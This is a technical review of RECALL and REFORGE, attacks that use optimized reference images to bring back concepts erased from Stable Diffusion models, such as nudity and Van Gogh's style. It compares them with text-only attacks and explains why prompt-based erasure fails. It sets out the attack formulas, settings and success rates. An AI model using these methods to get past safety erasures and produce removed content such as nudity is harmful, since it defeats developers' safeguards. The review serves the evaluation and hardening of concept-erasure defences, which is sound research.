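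Adding more of the reference doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues also varied the interval between additions, using models with churches or nudity erased. Adding the reference at every noise level biased some runs too strongly towards it, while waiting ten levels or more generally lowered success. Raising the amount beyond about 20% per addition also gradually lowered success. If the program follows the printed formula, this may be because large additions soon carry the latent well past the reference. Two additions of 40% already contribute 0.8 of the reference latent.

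The starting mixture involves a similar trade-off. Success rose with the reference's share of the starting image and levelled off above about 30%. Liu and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well the output matched the prompt, and found that the match was best at a share of about 25% and then declined. With a larger share of the wheat field, the attack recovers the style more often but is more likely to leave out the harbour.

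In the Van Gogh experiments, Liu and colleagues used one reference image for all 50 prompts. They generated it with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had not undergone erasure, from a short prompt that named only the style. The reference therefore did not have to show the subject of each prompt. In the church experiments, the attack worked with each of four different references, with success rates of 92% to 96% against ESD and 66% to 72% against UCE.

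The content of the reference matters. In a test on models with nudity erased, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference with pictures that did not show nudity, including one of a bird. The success rate fell towards that of the prompt alone, and the remaining successes came later in the search. Pictures that partly showed nudity gave intermediate results. This suggests that the attack depends on information about the concept in the reference, rather than on a disruption that any image could cause.

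Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the erased model is drawing on what it learned before the erasure and not copying the reference, because its outputs are varied. They measured this variety with LPIPS, a measure of the perceptual distance between images, on the UCE model with churches erased. The average distance was 0.26 for outputs from the reference alone, 0.37 for RECALL and 0.44 for prompts alone. RECALL's outputs are clearly not near-copies of one picture, but this doesn't show where the concept came from. Different prompts produce different compositions, which increases the distance even if every output takes its church from the reference. The problem is worse for a style, since a harbour and a bridge can have the same borrowed brushwork and still look very different.

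### REFORGE's rough copy

Zou and colleagues introduced REFORGE in March 2026. It starts from a simplified version of the reference image, whereas RECALL starts from a noisy version. In their main experiments, they used a model that could still depict the concept to generate a separate reference for each prompt, and they discarded any prompt whose reference didn't show the concept. In the running example, the reference is therefore already what the prompt requests, a harbour in Van Gogh's style.

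To simplify the picture, REFORGE first applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 47-by-47 square around it. It then reduces the picture to six colours and redraws the regions as strokes. These steps remove the fine brushwork that makes the picture look like a Van Gogh, but keep the position of the boats and the main colours of the water and sky.

The procedure closely resembles one that Meng and colleagues used to imitate human paintings when they tested SDEdit. They also used six colours, and their filter was 23 pixels wide on images half as wide, so it covered nearly the same share of the picture. In a test on photographs of churches, they simplified each photograph to between 3 and 50 colours and the model supplied the missing detail. The results became much more realistic from 3 colours to 6, but only slightly more so after that.

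With an erased model, the missing detail is what the developer tried to remove. REFORGE therefore puts some of it back before the model receives the image. To decide where, it runs the proxy model on the rough harbour and the prompt, and records the cross-attention maps. It combines maps from selected layers into one map A and divides it by its largest value:

M = A / max(A)

The result is a mask M with values from 0 to 1. If the attention values for the water, sky and quay are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, the mask values are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, so REFORGE changes the water fastest and the quay slowest.

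The mask is easy to interpret for an object such as a parachute, which occupies a definite area. A style has no single location, and Zou and colleagues classify Van Gogh's style as a global concept. Its mask may spread over much of the picture and so do less to direct the changes. They also found that the best point in the denoising process to record attention differed between concepts. On a scale where 1,000 is almost pure noise, 800 worked best for parachutes and 400 for Van Gogh's style.

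### A loss without the erased model

The search then brings the latent of the rough image closer to the latent of the reference:

L = (1/n) · ‖ z_ref − z_adv ‖²

x ← x − η · (∇L ⊙ M)

Here x is the image input, z_adv is its latent, n is the number of values in a latent, η is the step size, and ⊙ multiplies the gradient at each location by the mask's value there. The paper's text describes optimizing the latent, but the formula and algorithm change the image and re-encode it at each iteration. Unlike RECALL's detailed formula, this one subtracts the gradient, so it reduces the loss.

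The loss contains only two latents, both from the proxy's image encoder. It includes neither a noise prediction nor the prompt, which affects the search only through M, a multiplier applied to the computed gradient. The search doesn't use the erased model, which receives the finished image and the prompt afterward. If two developers erase Van Gogh's style with different methods, the search therefore produces the same image for both, given the same reference, prompt and settings.

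REFORGE's loss, like RECALL's, is zero when the adversarial latent equals the reference latent. RECALL's loss can in principle also be zero for images with nothing in common, whereas REFORGE's is zero only for images that the encoder maps to the reference latent. REFORGE's search has the simpler goal of undoing the simplification it started with.

The mask affects how quickly each area approaches that goal. As a rough model, suppose each iteration closes 1% of the remaining gap where the mask is 1, and proportionally less elsewhere. After 100 iterations, the water would have recovered about 63% of what the simplification removed, the sky 55% and the quay 18%. With enough iterations all three would return to the reference, and only an area where the mask is exactly zero would never change.

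REFORGE's output therefore falls between a rough painting and the original reference, with more of the original restored where attention was high. An attacker could make a similar image without optimization by blending the two pictures, using the mask as the blending weights. The results would differ somewhat because the encoder's gradient doesn't treat all pixels alike. Comparing the two results would show whether optimization has any advantage over blending.

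Zou and colleagues' comparison of loss functions suggests that where the optimization stops matters a great deal. They tried a cosine loss, an L2 loss and the mean squared error above, and the mean squared error gave the highest success for all three concepts they tested. The L2 distance and the mean squared error are lowest at the same point, and their gradients point in the same direction. They differ only in the size of the gradient, and so in how far the image moves in a given number of iterations. Zou and colleagues attribute the advantage of the mean squared error to more stable optimization, but this loss may also have left the image at a more effective distance from the reference, much as RECALL's intermediate images work better than the reference itself.

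The noise level at which the final generation starts also affects how much of the restored brushwork survives. If that level is high, the erased model would receive little more than the layout and colours already in the rough copy.

As in RECALL, the reference need not match the prompt closely. Zou and colleagues tested four randomly chosen references for each concept alongside one matched to the prompt, and success remained high with all of them. A wheat field can therefore replace the harbour as a source of Van Gogh's style. This weakens the objection that REFORGE succeeds only because the reference already shows what the prompt describes, although each reference still contains the erased concept.

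### What each method takes from its inputs

The two methods use the same ingredients at different points:

| | RECALL | REFORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Reference image | Supplies a quarter of the starting image, the latent for comparison, and the periodic additions | Supplies the layout and colours of the starting image, and the latent to match |
| Prompt | Affects both noise predictions in the loss, then the final generation | Affects the attention map, then the final generation |
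| Erased model | Supplies the noise predictions and their gradients, then generates the output | Generates the output |

RECALL also processes images with the erased model's encoder and decoder, which the erasure methods described earlier leave unchanged. Its information about the erasure therefore comes from the U-Net's noise predictions, which reflect changes to the U-Net itself and, through p, changes to the text encoder.

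RECALL can therefore adapt its image to a particular erasure. If ESD and UCE change the U-Net's response to the wheat field in different ways, the gradients differ, and so do the resulting images. REFORGE uses an image that resembles the reference, but its search gets no feedback from the erased model. Its successes therefore can't depend on a weakness that the search found in one erasure method.

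## How often does the erased concept return, and how much does each input contribute?

Liu and colleagues tested RECALL on forty erased models, covering every combination of ten erasure methods and four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Averaged over the ten methods, the concept returned in 73% of attempts for churches, 81% for nudity, and 97% for both Van Gogh's style and parachutes. But RECALL's inputs include a picture of the concept and a prompt that names it, and some erased models produce the concept when given either of these without any optimization. Comparing RECALL with simpler inputs gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes.

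### How the experiment counts successes

All forty models started as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The ten erasure methods are ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, Receler, ConceptPrune, FMN, SPM and DoCo. FMN redirects the model's attention away from the concept, SPM adds small adapters to the network, and DoCo uses adversarial training. Liu and colleagues used 142 prompts for nudity and 50 for each of the other concepts.

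Liu and colleagues scored the outputs with automatic detectors. A nudity output counted as a success if NudeNet detected an exposed body part with a confidence of at least 0.45. A church or parachute counted if an image classifier ranked the object first among all its classes. The test for Van Gogh's style was much looser, because a style classifier only had to rank him in its top ten.

This choice has a large effect on success rates. *ReLAPSe* reprints results for the Van Gogh prompts on an ESD model under stricter rules. The plain prompt succeeded 2% of the time when Van Gogh had to rank first and 16% when he had to rank in the top three, compared with 26% under the top-ten rule in Liu and colleagues' experiment. For UnlearnDiffAtk, the text-only attack, the three figures are 32%, 76% and 96%. The Van Gogh successes reported below therefore include many pictures for which the classifier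 ranked another artist higher.

The table gives average success rates, as percentages, from the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper. "Unoptimized pair" means the prompt plus the unaltered reference image.

| Concept | Prompt alone | Image alone | Unoptimized pair | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 24.30 | 9.01 | 27.74 | 63.87 | 80.77 |
| Van Gogh's style | 59.60 | 0.00 | 37.20 | 97.20 | 97.40 |
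| Church | 26.40 | 15.20 | 34.60 | 62.40 | 73.40 |
| Parachute | 19.00 | 83.20 | 69.20 | 59.80 | 97.00 |

The ICLR version has the same averages. In both versions, RECALL's ten church results average 73.6, which differs negligibly from the reported average. RECALL's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk ranges from 0.2 points (one image in 500) for Van Gogh's style to 37.2 points for parachutes.

### What the image and the optimization add

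The ICLR version adds two sets of nudity prompts. The MMA set contains prompts produced by the text search in MMA-Diffusion, and the ART set contains harmless-sounding prompts that led ordinary generators to produce harmful pictures. On the MMA set, Liu and colleagues report 21.25% for the prompt alone, 41.80% for the unoptimized pair and 88.20% for RECALL. On the ART set, the figures are 2.73%, 5.70% and 65.44%.

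Subtracting these averages from one another separates the gain from adding the reference image to the prompt from the further gain when RECALL replaces that image with an optimized one. Both are in percentage points:

| Prompts | Adding the reference image | Optimizing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original set | +3.44 | +53.03 |
| Nudity, MMA set | +20.55 | +46.40 |
| Nudity, ART set | +2.97 | +59.74 |
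| Van Gogh's style | −22.40 | +60.20 |
| Church | +8.20 | +38.80 |
| Parachute | +50.20 | +27.80 |

The reference image accounts for most of the attack's success on parachutes but contributes little for churches or the original nudity prompts. For Van Gogh's style, adding the image makes the attack less successful.

One reason may be that adding any image lowers the success rate. Liu and colleagues also paired each prompt with a "randomly initialized" image. Compared with the prompt alone, average success fell from 24.30% to 10.49% for nudity, from 59.60% to 26.20% for Van Gogh's style, from 26.40% to 13.60% for churches and from 19.00% to 15.40% for parachutes. Success was higher with the reference image than with the random one by 17.25, 11.00, 21.00 and 53.80 percentage points respectively, so the reference's content seems to help with every concept, including Van Gogh's style. It isn't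 clear whether the random image was pure noise or the mixture from which RECALL starts, which is one quarter reference. If it was the mixture, these differences understate how much the reference helps.

The prompt's contribution also varies. Adding it to the reference image raised success by 18.73 points for nudity, 37.20 for Van Gogh's style and 19.40 for churches, but lowered it by 14.00 for parachutes. The parachute average hides opposite effects in different erased models:

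| Parachute model | Prompt alone | Image alone | Unoptimized pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4 | 20 | 94 |
| Receler | 2 | 88 | 32 |

On the ESD model, the two inputs together succeeded far more often than their separate results would suggest, but on the Receler model, naming the parachute usually removed it from the picture. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with neither input, but a parachute would rarely appear by chance. If it never did, the interaction defined earlier is +70 points for ESD and −58 for Receler. The detectors' thresholds may exaggerate both figures, but whether an image and a prompt reinforce each other clearly depends on the erasure method.

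### What the optimization step contains

The gain from optimization is large for every concept, but it isn't all due to the gradient updates, because RECALL also repeatedly adds some of the reference latent to the adversarial latent. Liu and colleagues tested the attack without these additions on four models. Success on churches fell from 96% to 74% for ESD and from 68% to 34% for UCE, still 28 and 26 points above the unoptimized pair of reference image and text prompt. For Van Gogh's style, the attack without additions beat the unoptimized pair by 42 points on ESD but scored 6 points lower than the pair on UCE.

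RECALL also gets up to 50 attempts per prompt, whereas the unoptimized pair apparently gets one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed in 64% of cases. Attempts within one search aren't independent because they use similar images, so the real advantage must be smaller. Giving the unoptimized pair 50 attempts with different random noise would show how much smaller.

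These experiments come closest to changing both inputs with the MMA prompts. MMA-Diffusion had already optimized the prompts, though to get past filters, and RECALL then optimized an image to go with each. The optimized prompts alone succeeded in 21.25% of cases. Optimized images succeeded in 80.77% of cases with the original nudity prompts and in 88.20% with the optimized prompts.

The two sets of prompts describe different scenes, so the last 7.43 points can't be credited to prompt optimization. The difference also varies by model, with the MMA prompts succeeding more often on AdvUnlearn (82.81% against 60.56%) but less often on MACE (53.12% against 71.83%). A fair test would run RECALL on one set of prompts, in both the original wording and an optimized version.

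### Remembering the concept or copying the image

When the erased model generates a parachute, it may just be copying the one in the reference image, and a generator that had never learned about parachutes might copy it too. This is a simpler explanation than Liu and colleagues' view that the erased model still retains the concept. The reference image alone produced a parachute in 83.20% of attempts overall, and in at least 84% on nine of the ten models. The overall rate is higher than with UnlearnDiffAtk or the unoptimized pair.

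This objection is weaker for the other concepts. The image alone succeeded in 15.20% of attempts for churches, 9.01% for nudity and none for Van Gogh's style. The last result is surprising, since the reference was meant to be in Van Gogh's style and the classifier only had to rank him in its top ten. Either the classifier didn't recognize the style in the reference, or the generator lost it when it had no prompt. If the generator lost it, copying could still contribute to the full attack, because a prompt that asks for Van Gogh may help the model keep brushwork it would otherwise smooth away.

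The evidence against copying is much the same for nudity as for churches. Three other reference images from the internet gave success rates of 72% to 87% on ESD and 75% to 78% on UCE. On UCE, the average perceptual distance between outputs was 0.20 for the image alone, 0.42 for RECALL and 0.46 for the prompt alone. RECALL's distance fell to 0.23 when the search started from the clean reference instead of the noisy mixture, so the noisy start prevents near-copies of the whole picture.

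Outputs this varied could still copy part of the reference image. The first version of the paper acknowledges that the reference can introduce "background biases" and make the outputs look more like it. The conclusion of the ICLR version omits this limitation.

The two explanations may both be partly right, since a model that retains some information about parachutes could also copy from an image of one. To test them, researchers could train a generator on data with no parachutes and give it RECALL's finished images and prompts. Its success rate would measure copying, and any higher rate in the erased model would be evidence of retained information. A small generator would take less compute to train. Researchers could also run the test without training a new generator by inventing an object that no existing model has seen, drawing a reference image of it and running the attack with its made-up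 name. If the object appears in the output, it must have come from the image.

Other controls could use the existing models. Liu and colleagues report results for the unaltered reference without a prompt, but not for the optimized image without a prompt. If the optimized image still produced a parachute with no prompt, or with a prompt for an empty lake, the parachute must come from the image. Researchers could also compare the parachute in each output with the one in the reference, instead of comparing whole outputs with one another. Finally, they could raise the noise level until no trace of the supplied parachute remains, because success at that level would be hard to explain by copying.

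### Results against AdvUnlearn

On nudity, RECALL's advantage over UnlearnDiffAtk is clearest against AdvUnlearn, which trains a model against adversarial prompts. Of the 142 prompts, 2 (1.41%) succeeded unmodified, 12 (8.45%) succeeded with UnlearnDiffAtk and 86 (60.56%) with RECALL. Copying the unaltered reference image doesn't explain this result, because that image succeeded in 4.23% of attempts alone and 7.04% with the text prompt. The extra attempts and repeated additions of the reference image could still explain part of the gap.

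The church results are similar, with 0% for the prompt alone, 4% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 62% for RECALL. For parachutes, RECALL reached 94% against 14% for UnlearnDiffAtk, but the image alone reached 88%. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk also scored high, at 84% against RECALL's 92%.

The ICLR version adds CCE, the text-only attack that learns a free vector instead of searching for real words. Against AdvUnlearn, CCE succeeded in 37.32% of attempts for nudity, 48% for parachutes and 58% for churches. On churches, RECALL therefore leads UnlearnDiffAtk by 58 points but CCE by only 4, or two pictures out of 50. On the ART prompts, RECALL reached 32.03%, CCE 28.12% and UnlearnDiffAtk 0.78%. AdvUnlearn seems to resist searches over real words much better than it resists a free vector, so comparing RECALL only with UnlearnDiffAtk exaggerates the benefit of using an image.

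RECALL has the highest average on every set of prompts, but it doesn't do best against every model, although Liu and colleagues describe its performance as consistently superior. With churches erased, CCE did better than RECALL against MACE (60% vs. 50%) and Receler (26% vs. 20%), and UnlearnDiffAtk did better than RECALL against RECE (52% vs. 46%).

### REFORGE's results

REFORGE prepares its image without using the erased model. Zou and colleagues tested it on six erasure methods and three concepts, with 150 prompts for nudity, 45 for parachutes and 48 for Van Gogh's style. The style classifier had to rank Van Gogh first, and each attack could generate at most ten pictures with the erased model. The table compares REFORGE with the plain prompt, in per cent:

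| Erasure method | Nudity: prompt | Nudity: REFORGE | Parachute: prompt | Parachute: REFORGE | Van Gogh: prompt | Van Gogh: REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.00 | 65.33 | 15.55 | 93.33 | 58.33 | 64.58 |
| UCE | 54.66 | 69.33 | 6.66 | 71.11 | 100.00 | 97.91 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.66 | 62.66 | 4.44 | 57.77 | 14.58 | 20.83 |
| DoCo | 76.00 | 89.33 | 46.66 | 91.11 | 70.83 | 83.33 |
| MACE | 24.00 | 14.66 | 6.66 | 11.11 | 83.33 | 83.33 |
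| ConceptPrune | 94.66 | 98.00 | 95.55 | 97.77 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Average | 47.66 | 66.55 | 29.25 | 70.36 | 71.17 | 74.99 |

REFORGE has the highest average for each concept, but its lead over the plain prompt ranges from 41.11 points for parachutes to 3.82 for Van Gogh's style. On several of the erased models, the plain prompt already restored the concept so often that an attack could add little. On UCE and ConceptPrune, for example, it restored Van Gogh's style every time.

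The text-only baselines were also weak. SneakyPrompt averaged 32.88% for nudity, 17.40% for parachutes and 35.76% for Van Gogh's style, all below the plain prompt's averages. Ring-A-Bell did better, averaging 58.55%, 38.51% and 62.49%, and it beat REFORGE on nudity against ESD, DoCo and ConceptPrune.

MACE is the main exception to REFORGE's success. For nudity, REFORGE succeeded in 14.66% of attempts, less than the 24.00% for the plain prompt without an adversarial image. For parachutes, it succeeded in 11.11%, compared with 17.77% for Ring-A-Bell. RECALL succeeded against MACE in 71.83% of attempts for nudity and 100% for parachutes. RECALL can adapt its image to the erased model, which may explain some of the difference, but the two papers also used different prompts, references and numbers of attempts.

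Zou and colleagues didn't test the unaltered reference image. This matters because each prompt in their main experiments had its own reference, which already showed the concept, so a generator that returned every reference unchanged would score close to 100%. They also didn't test the rough, simplified image from which REFORGE starts, the natural baseline for measuring what its optimization adds.

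Liu and colleagues' parachute results show why these baselines are needed. On the same six erasure methods, their unoptimized pair averaged 71.0%, about the same as REFORGE's 70.36%. REFORGE's optimization may still help, since the experiments differed in several ways and REFORGE hides some of the reference's detail. Results for individual methods also varied widely, with the unoptimized pair reaching 72% on MACE against REFORGE's 11.11%, and 50% on DoCo against REFORGE's 91.11%. Measuring what REFORGE adds requires testing both in the same experiment.

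### Fidelity to the prompt

An attack that brings back Van Gogh's style but leaves out the harbour the prompt asked for has only partly succeeded. Both papers report CLIP scores, which are higher when a picture matches a prompt more closely. Liu and colleagues compared attacks across six erasure methods and four concepts, scoring only the pictures from successful attacks. RECALL averaged 30.28, UnlearnDiffAtk 28.00 and P4D 25.00.

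The averages by concept are less one-sided:

| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 28.55 | 30.33 | 31.05 |
| Van Gogh's style | 28.86 | 32.25 | 33.98 |
| Church | 28.67 | 28.53 | 30.75 |
| Parachute | 25.92 | 30.00 | 31.56 |

RECALL comes close to the unerased model on three of the four concepts. For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk scored higher than RECALL on UCE (28.97 against 27.82) and Receler (30.89 against 27.73), although Liu and colleagues write that RECALL has the highest score in every setting.

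RECALL's overall advantage makes sense because it leaves the prompt unchanged, while UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D insert unrelated words. CCE's average of 20.01 is less informative because, in the examples that Liu and colleagues list, CCE's entire prompt is its learned vector, so the generator received no description of what to draw.

The CLIP scores give some support to the view that RECALL isn't simply reproducing the reference image. On the UCE models, starting from the clean reference instead of the noisy mixture lowered the score from 31.31 to 25.64 for nudity and from 27.82 to 23.75 for churches. However, the score can't distinguish a copied parachute from a newly generated one, because both match a prompt about a parachute.

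REFORGE's CLIP scores are almost the same as the plain prompt's: 24.19 against 23.55 for nudity, 25.43 against 25.27 for parachutes, and 27.08 against 26.99 for Van Gogh's style. Here too, the averages appear to cover only successful attacks. Where SneakyPrompt never succeeded, Zou and colleagues averaged in a score of zero. This lowers its parachute score from 22.68 to 15.12 and makes its pictures look much less faithful than they were. High scores are also less meaningful for REFORGE than for RECALL, because REFORGE's references were matched to the prompts.

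### Newer text-only attacks

Text-only attacks have improved since UnlearnDiffAtk appeared in 2023. RECORD, introduced in *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025), has much the same aim as P4D but uses coordinate descent, which improves one part of the prompt at a time. RECORD appeared a few months before RECALL, but neither version of RECALL's paper includes it as a baseline.

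The results in *ReLAPSe* suggest that text prompts alone can defeat AdvUnlearn. ReLAPSe's language model trains on either a single target picture or a set of them. The single-picture version succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 93.66% of cases for nudity, 92% for churches and 94% for parachutes, compared with 60.56%, 62% and 94% for RECALL. ZIUM, another text-only attack in the same comparison, reached 91.50% for nudity and 70% for churches.

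These figures aren't directly comparable, because the same baselines had different success rates in different experiments. Against AdvUnlearn on nudity, the plain prompt succeeded in 1.41% of cases in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but in 7.70% in one of *ReLAPSe*'s tables and 21.10% in another. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8.45% of cases in Liu and colleagues' experiment and about 21% in both *ReLAPSe* tables. The tests in *ReLAPSe* were evidently easier to pass. Still, ReLAPSe's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity is about 72 percentage points, compared with RECALL's 52, so an easier test is unlikely to explain all of its success.

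ReLAPSe also samples several prompts for each case and counts a success if any of them works. The single-picture version can train for up to 1,000 steps with eight candidate prompts per step, or 8,000 candidates for one target. RECALL makes at most 1,000 small updates to its latent and takes about 65 seconds. After its long initial training, the shared version of ReLAPSe can write new prompts without another search, and it still reached 84.51% against AdvUnlearn on nudity.

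*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAP, an attack that works without the erased model's weights. A language model writes ordinary-sounding prompts and improves them over at most 100 generated pictures, guided by a detector, an aesthetic score and a measure of fidelity to the original prompt. On 200 nudity prompts and five erasure methods, BEAP's success rate averaged 97.8%, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. BEAP needed an average of 32.1 pictures per prompt, including failed searches.

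On the same five erasure methods (UCE, ESD, MACE, SPM and Receler), RECALL averaged 79.2% and UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 62.5% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. RECALL's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk was therefore 16.6 points, compared with 41.6 points for BEAP. This comparison is again indirect, and it leaves out AdvUnlearn, where adding an image might help most.

In evaluating BEAP, Komaei Koma and colleagues used one nudity detector during the search and a different one to judge the final pictures. RECALL's evaluation would benefit from a second detector too, since Liu and colleagues describe only one per concept. Using a separate detector to judge the results matters when an attack keeps trying until a detector responds, because each new picture is another chance for that detector to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of pictures at random, 50 attempts would produce at least one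 false success in about 39% of cases.

No published experiment appears to compare RECALL or REFORGE with these newer text-only attacks under the same conditions. *ReLAPSe* discusses RECALL but doesn't test it, and BEAP's baselines are Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. RECALL's advantage over text-only attacks is therefore established only for the older ones. A fair comparison would run all of the attacks on the same erased weights and prompts, with equal numbers of generated pictures and a separate detector for the final count. It would also include AdvUnlearn and the unoptimized pair.

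## Why does splitting the attack weaken erasure that acts only on text?

Against AdvUnlearn, RECALL brought nudity back far more often than a search over words did. A common explanation is that erasure breaks the link between a concept's name and its appearance but leaves the model able to draw the concept. *TINA* makes this case against erasure methods in general, and *VisualErase* (2026), which introduces a new erasure method, starts from the same diagnosis. The argument has four steps:

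1. Developers compute or train an erasure on prompts that name the concept.
2. The erasure changes how the U-Net responds to those prompts when generation starts from noise.
3. A supplied image changes the latent from which generation starts.
4. The erasure never constrained the U-Net's response to that latent, so the concept can return.

The methods' formulas show both the use of prompts and the change to the starting latent. Measurements show that most erasure methods work reasonably well when generation starts from noise. The last step of the argument is an inference, and it fits some erasure methods better than others.

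### What the erasure methods constrain

UCE's loss, as derived by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, contains only text embeddings and the matrices that turn them into keys and values. *Empty SPACE* (2026) edits the same matrices and also makes them sparse. A name has the same keys and values whether the latent holds noise or a parachute, so UCE's edit still applies when the latent changes. However, the edit is limited because it changes only what the text contributes to the picture.

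Methods that edit only the text encoder have the same limitation to a greater degree, because they leave the U-Net's weights unchanged. Examples are the preferred version of AdvUnlearn and HiRM, a method from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) that updates only the first block of the text encoder. The U-Net can therefore still draw a parachute, and the developer has only made it harder to request one in words.

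ESD and Receler do train on latents. According to Gandikota and colleagues, ESD uses the model it is training to generate partly denoised pictures from the concept's name, then corrects the model's predictions for those pictures. Huang and colleagues do the same in Receler. The pictures should show the concept early in training and less of it as the erasure takes hold, so the model is trained less on removing a concept that is already visible. Neither method trains on supplied pictures, and neither erasure loss covers a picture of the concept paired with an empty prompt.

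It is reasonable to expect weaker erasure in those untrained cases, but training can also change a network's behaviour on inputs it never saw.

### A one-number example

In Stable Diffusion, the U-Net adds the output of a cross-attention layer to the features it already has. Suppose a single number measures how much "parachute" those features contain:

new amount = amount in the latent + amount added by the text

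For example, one latent might carry 0.8 of a parachute from a supplied picture, while another is pure noise and carries 0. The prompt is "a parachute over a lake".

| Model | Text adds | Result from noise | Result from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Erased, text made neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Erased, text steers away | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

If the text is neutral, the erasure looks complete in any test that starts from noise, but all of the parachute supplied by the image remains. If the text steers away from the concept, it removes some of the parachute, and a second step of −0.5 would lower the remaining 0.3 to −0.2, removing the rest.

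UCE with a neutral substitute resembles the middle row, and ESD resembles the last. Write D for the difference that the concept's name makes to the original model's noise prediction, e₀(z_t, c) − e₀(z_t). ESD trains the model to predict e₀(z_t) − η · D for the name. If training leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged, classifier-free guidance then gives

ê = e₀(z_t) − s · η · D

With a typical guidance strength s of 7.5 and η = 1, the erased model pushes away from the concept by 7.5 · D at each step, whereas the original model pushed towards it by the same amount. This push depends on the prompt. If the prompt is empty, guidance has no difference to amplify, so ESD doesn't steer away from the concept.

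The example leaves out most of what a U-Net does. Self-attention and convolution layers also process the parachute in the latent, and they could strengthen or remove a faint one. Image-to-image generation shrinks the supplied latent and adds noise first, so the U-Net would receive less than 0.8. A substitute such as "sky" may also overwrite the parachute instead of adding nothing. So the example can explain why a text edit doesn't necessarily remove a supplied parachute, but not how often the parachute remains.

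### Finishing a picture that the original model began

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the starting latent more directly. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and an erased model then completed the unfinished latent. A classifier judged whether the resulting images showed the erased concept, which was one of ten objects or three painters' styles.

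The usual argument applies less well to two methods in the comparison. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The table gives classifier accuracy in per cent. Lower is better in the first four columns of figures. Higher is better in the last column, which measures how well the model still generates other things.

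| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

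When the original model generated the whole picture, the classifier found the concept in 78.0% of pictures. UCE almost never drew the concept from a plain prompt, but when another model ran the first tenth of the steps, UCE's finished pictures showed the concept more than half as often as the original model's did. This is good evidence for the fourth step of the argument, at least for UCE, RECE and ESD.

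After five steps the latent is still mostly noise, and fine detail such as brushwork has not formed. The erased model must add that detail itself, which it could hardly do if erasure had removed the concept. This suggests that the model does more than copy the concept from its input. However, the layout and main colours may already be in the latent, and for some objects these could be enough for a classifier to detect the concept.

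The two versions of ESD also differ as the argument predicts. ESD-u, which alters layers other than cross-attention, did better than ESD-x at both stopping points, especially after ten steps.

STEREO and gradient ascent are evidence against a strong form of the argument. STEREO's adversarial search is over prompts, yet it held completion to 3.2% after five steps, so training against text can also change how a model handles an unfinished picture. Both methods did much more damage to unrelated concepts than UCE did, possibly because of this wider effect. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish "guidance-based avoidance", where the model avoids a concept it can still draw, from "destruction-based removal", where it becomes unlikely to draw the concept by any means. They don't treat the division as absolute, and STEREO's rise from 3.2% to 21.2% supports that view.

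Another test added extra noise after each denoising step, without using a picture or an optimized prompt. The noise pushed generation off its usual path, and the test kept the image closest to the concept from several runs. The concept appeared in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x and 21.9% for UCE, but in only 1.1% for STEREO. Choosing the best of several images inflates these rates, but they still suggest that erasure can also fail on latents that weren't made from pictures of the concept.

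The inpainting results are harder to use. Classifier accuracy was between 61.7% and 69.1% for every erased model, including the one that gradient ascent had damaged most. The classifier was given the whole picture, and the part outside the mask still showed the concept, so a model could score highly even if it filled the gap with something else. CLIP similarity inside the mask is a better measure. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

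### Why adversarial training on prompts doesn't cover images

AdvUnlearn, Receler and RECE all look for text that revives the concept and then erase the concept for that text too. In AdvUnlearn, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the search for a harmful prompt c′ solves

minimize over c′:  E ‖ e_θ(z_t, c′) − e₀(z_t, c) ‖²

where e_θ is the erased model and c′ must stay close to the concept's name c. The latent z_t appears in the formula, but only as part of the average. The training program draws it at random and never searches for a z_t that makes erasure fail.

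Receler's search has nearly the same objective. It optimizes a vector appended to the concept's embedding, again with sampled latents. RECE's closed-form search, by Gong and colleagues, doesn't use latents.

Each round of such a search therefore extends the erasure to more prompts, but doesn't deliberately extend it to more pictures. In the one-number example, each round finds more phrases that still add some parachute and reduces their contribution to zero, but it leaves the 0.8 in the supplied latent unchanged.

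Comparing RECE with UCE shows the effect fairly cleanly, because RECE is UCE plus the repeated search. In the experiment by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, the repeated search cut the success of UnlearnDiffAtk by 73%, from 26.8% to 7.2%. It cut completion after five steps by only 15%, and after ten steps by 27%. The search therefore gave some protection against completion, but much less than against prompts.

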